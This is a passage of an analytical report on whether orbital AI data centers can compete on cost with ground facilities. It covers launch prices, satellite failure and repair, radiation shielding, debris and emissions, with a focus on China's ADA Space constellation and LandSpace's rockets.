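McCalip's model assumes that satellites are in sunlight for only 60 percent of each orbit. In a dawn-dusk orbit, they would get much more. But at the model's price of $22 per watt for satellite hardware, a gigawatt of satellites would still cost $22 billion even with constant sunlight and free launches, more than the whole ground center.

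ADA Space's current orders average 30 million yuan per satellite, or about $11,000 per kilogram if each weighs 400 kilograms. That price includes the computer and the company's profit, but mass production would still have to lower it greatly for computing in orbit to compete with the ground.

In McCalip's model, orbit would be slightly cheaper than the ground, at $15.4 billion, if launches cost $30 per kilogram, hardware cost $10 per watt, and satellites generated nearly three times as much power for their weight. McCalip thinks only SpaceX could meet these conditions, because it builds both the rockets and the satellites.

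### Whether launch prices will fall far enough

The Google team bases its forecast on SpaceX's price per kilogram, which has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass the company has launched has doubled. If that continues, the price could drop below $200 by about 2035. SpaceX would first have to launch another 370,000 tonnes, which would take about 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each, or 180 a year. If it launched only 104,000 tonnes, the price would be about $300.

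A trend from smaller rockets may not hold for one as new as Starship, so the team also estimated costs from Starship's planned design. A launch would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram if it used each rocket once, $60 if it used every part ten times, and $15 if it used every part a hundred times. Much of the saving comes from the rocket's size, even without reuse.

The team cites estimates that up to 75 percent of SpaceX's launch price is profit, so a cost of $60 to SpaceX could still mean a price of almost $250 for its customers. SpaceX could launch its own computing satellites at cost, so it would break even long before Google or a startup that buys launches from it.

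Other rocket companies may need to keep their savings to cover losses. LandSpace lost about 3.8 billion yuan from 2023 to 2025 and expects its first profit in 2029, 钛媒体 reports.

### How long the hardware lasts, and who repairs it

Early satellite failures raise the cost of each hour of computing delivered. Turyshev calculates that over five years, the increase is 27 percent if 10 percent of satellites fail each year and 58 percent if 20 percent do. Chips in orbit also fall behind newer ones on the ground. If chips on the ground improve by 20 percent a year, the increase at the 10 percent failure rate becomes 93 percent.

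Chips on the ground age too, so part of that penalty applies everywhere. But a ground operator can replace old chips and keep the building, power supply and cooling, which make up more than half of the construction cost. Without a repair service, a satellite operator also loses the solar panels and radiators when the satellite burns up.

Robots could replace parts in orbit, but launching the parts would be expensive. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* estimates that each megawatt would need about 400 maintenance jobs a year, about 70 of them repairs and the rest planned replacements, using about 6.6 tonnes of parts and supplies. A gigawatt would need more than a thousand jobs a day and 6,600 tonnes a year. Even at $200 per kilogram, launching those supplies would cost $1.3 billion a year, more than van Berkel's figure for the entire running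 cost of a ground center.

Robotic repair would also save little weight. Replacing whole satellites every five years, at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, takes 8 tonnes per megawatt each year, compared with 6.6 tonnes for repairs. The main benefit of repairs would be newer chips. Google's team suggests handling failures more simply, by launching spare chips and not repairing broken ones.

### Counting the launches

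Launching ADA Space's 2,800 satellites would take 280 to 350 Zhuque-2E flights, at eight to ten satellites per flight. At twelve flights a year, a pace LandSpace has not yet sustained, that would take 23 to 29 years. If each satellite lasts five years, maintaining the full constellation would take 56 to 70 flights a year.

For comparison, China made 70 orbital launches in the first nine months of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026). The article attributes all of them to the commercial sector, but it is probably counting every Chinese launch. LandSpace's prospectus, cited by 虎嗅网, lists only 50 commercial launches in 2025. Those launches carried 311 satellites. At that rate, launching Star-Compute alone would take nine years.

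The number of flights would probably be higher, because the 400 training satellites would be much larger than those launched in October. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, each satellite would weigh about 1.5 tonnes even if its chips were efficient enough to need only 38 kilowatts. A Zhuque-2E could carry two of these, which would raise the total to 440–500 flights. With today's chips, one training satellite would weigh about 24 tonnes, far more than the rocket can lift.

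### What Zhuque-3 changes

Zhuque-3 first reached orbit on 3 December 2025, but its first stage failed to land. On the second flight, on 19 August 2026, the first stage landed on its legs in Gansu province about eight minutes after liftoff. This was China's first recovery of an orbital rocket's first stage on land, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). A state-built Long March-10B had landed in a net at sea on 10 July. Zhuque-3's payload, a satellite from a LandSpace subsidiary, also carried an AI computer.

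LandSpace told Global Times that the first stage makes up about 70 percent of a rocket's cost and fuel only 1 to 3 percent (*Zhuque-3 Y2 landmark recovery test marks China’s dual-track reusable rocket development*, 2026). If repairs between flights cost nothing, flying a first stage three times cuts the cost of each flight to about 53 percent of a new rocket's, and flying it ten times cuts it to 37 percent. The cost cannot fall below 30 percent, because every flight uses up a second stage.

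Reusing first stages therefore does not lower launch prices enough for orbital data centers. Thirty percent of Xu's 40,000 yuan is 12,000 yuan, or about $1,700 per kilogram, more than twice the highest break-even price for a satellite as light as Starlink's. Cheap steel and a larger rocket will help Zhuque-3, but a price in the hundreds of dollars per kilogram probably also requires a reusable second stage, which SpaceX intends for Starship.

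Zhuque-3 would reduce the number of flights more. It can lift 14.2 tonnes when LandSpace does not recover the first stage, according to *朱雀三号遥二实现国内首次火箭陆地回收 蓝箭航天冲刺IPO拿下关键砝码* (杨, 2026). LandSpace has won a contract to launch internet satellites 18 at a time. If 18 Star-Compute satellites also fit, the full network would need about 156 flights.

LandSpace can build about 20 of these rockets a year. 虎嗅网 calculates that this would allow 60 flights if each first stage flew three times, and 160 if it flew eight times. Reaching 160 would require a 45-day turnaround, which SpaceX took three and a half years to achieve. The calculation ignores the existing shortage of launch pads, and the factory would have to build a new second stage for every flight. LandSpace planned to refly the recovered stage within six months, so the first evidence on reuse should come by February 2027.

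ADA Space will also have to compete for those flights. Chinese companies and agencies plan more than 220,000 internet satellites, and Zhuque-3 already has orders from the two largest networks. Xia Dongkun, executive president of the rocket company Galactic Energy, described the situation as "more satellites than rockets" in China Daily's *Private rocket-making firms eye reusability as key growth driver* (2026). Galactic Energy's reusable rocket, Pallas 1, reached orbit on 1 September but has not tried to land. Tianlong-3, another company's rocket, failed in April.

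### Ordinary or hardened chips

Shielding ordinary chips is usually the cheapest way to protect an AI computer from radiation. Google assumes a layer of aluminium 10 millimetres thick, which weighs 27 kilograms per square metre. Enclosing a server the size of Nvidia's DGX H100 would take about 50 kilograms of aluminium, which would cost about 2 million yuan to launch at Xu's price. If hardened chips used ten times as much power for the same work, a 10-kilowatt computer would need 100 kilowatts, and the extra panels and radiators would weigh several tonnes.

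Radiation still causes errors in shielded chips. In Google's test, the memory had about one uncorrectable error per 44 rads of radiation. In orbit, each chip would have roughly three or four such errors a year, so a server with eight chips would stop about every two weeks. Software can handle this by saving its work and restarting. A sensible design therefore uses ordinary chips for AI and hardened ones for the systems that steer the satellite and restart the computer. Van Berkel notes that Starlink's satellites already carry some hardened chips.

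China has difficulty buying radiation-hardened chips and advanced AI chips because American export controls cover both. Chinese companies can shield their own commercial chips, but each design needs its own radiation test. ADA Space has not disclosed which chips it uses, so outsiders cannot judge how well they will last. The MetaX processors on the Three-Body satellite launched in July could provide useful evidence if their developers publish the error rates.

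Less efficient chips make a satellite heavier but do not change the break-even launch price, because a ground center using the same chips would also need more electricity.

### Debris and emissions

A one-gram fragment moving at 10 kilometres a second has as much energy as a one-tonne car at 36 kilometres an hour. It can destroy a computer, and a larger collision creates more fragments. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* sets a target of losing 1 to 3 percent of satellites a year from all causes. At that rate, ADA Space's full network would lose 28 to 84 satellites a year. Any that could no longer steer would endanger their neighbours until they fell out of orbit.

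Satellites also pollute the upper atmosphere when they burn up. Van Berkel cites a NOAA simulation of 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entering each year. In the simulation, the aluminium oxide they left changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by about 1.5 degrees and affected the ozone hole. If Star-Compute's satellites weighed 400 kilograms each, about 220 tonnes of them would re-enter each year. For a one-gigawatt data center at Turyshev's typical weight, the figure would be about 8,000 tonnes.

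Studies disagree about carbon emissions mainly because they compare orbit with different power sources on the ground. Sarwar, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Orbital AI Computing*, calculate 162 to 198 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour for a DGX H100 in orbit, depending on the rocket, against 34 for a computer on the ground with its own solar panels and batteries. The study uses a model from *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025), which also finds much higher emissions in orbit, so the two results are not independent.

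*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing computing in orbit with natural gas power, which emits about 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. It counts only the carbon dioxide from the launch, not from making the satellite or the fuel. Together, the studies suggest that computing in orbit could be cleaner than using gas power but is clearly worse than using solar power on the ground.

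### Why the case is different in China

Moving data centers to orbit uses less grid power but more rockets and advanced chips. That tradeoff might eventually make sense for an American company with access to Starship and Nvidia's chips, but it suits China badly. Liu Jingjing of Dongfang Tiansuan says that ground data centers in China can still meet demand, while rockets and chips are among the country's main weaknesses in space computing. Cheap electricity also lowers the break-even launch price, which is about $140 per kilogram at six cents per kilowatt-hour, a fortieth of Xu's figure.

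In *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power*, Chinese researchers instead recommend space computing for places that ground networks do not reach, data that satellites cannot send down fast enough, and tasks that cannot wait. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), a study of satellite data centers, concludes that they are feasible but not yet competitive on cost. It also finds them most promising for data collected in space.

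In-orbit processing is affordable even at today's Chinese launch prices, because a small computer can do much of the work. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and other devices, performs up to 275 trillion operations a second on 60 watts. At Chenguang-1's weight per kilowatt, supplying another 60 watts would add about 4 kilograms to a satellite. Launching that extra weight costs 160,000 yuan, about half a percent of the average price of an ADA Space satellite. The computer could pay for itself by finding a few useful images in time.

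This argument supports putting modest computers on many imaging satellites. It is weaker support for 2,800 dedicated computing satellites, because each would need enough work that a small onboard computer cannot do and that cannot wait until the data reaches the ground. Some of that work could come from running larger AI models and from processing data for older satellites that lack a good computer, but the demand is still unproven.
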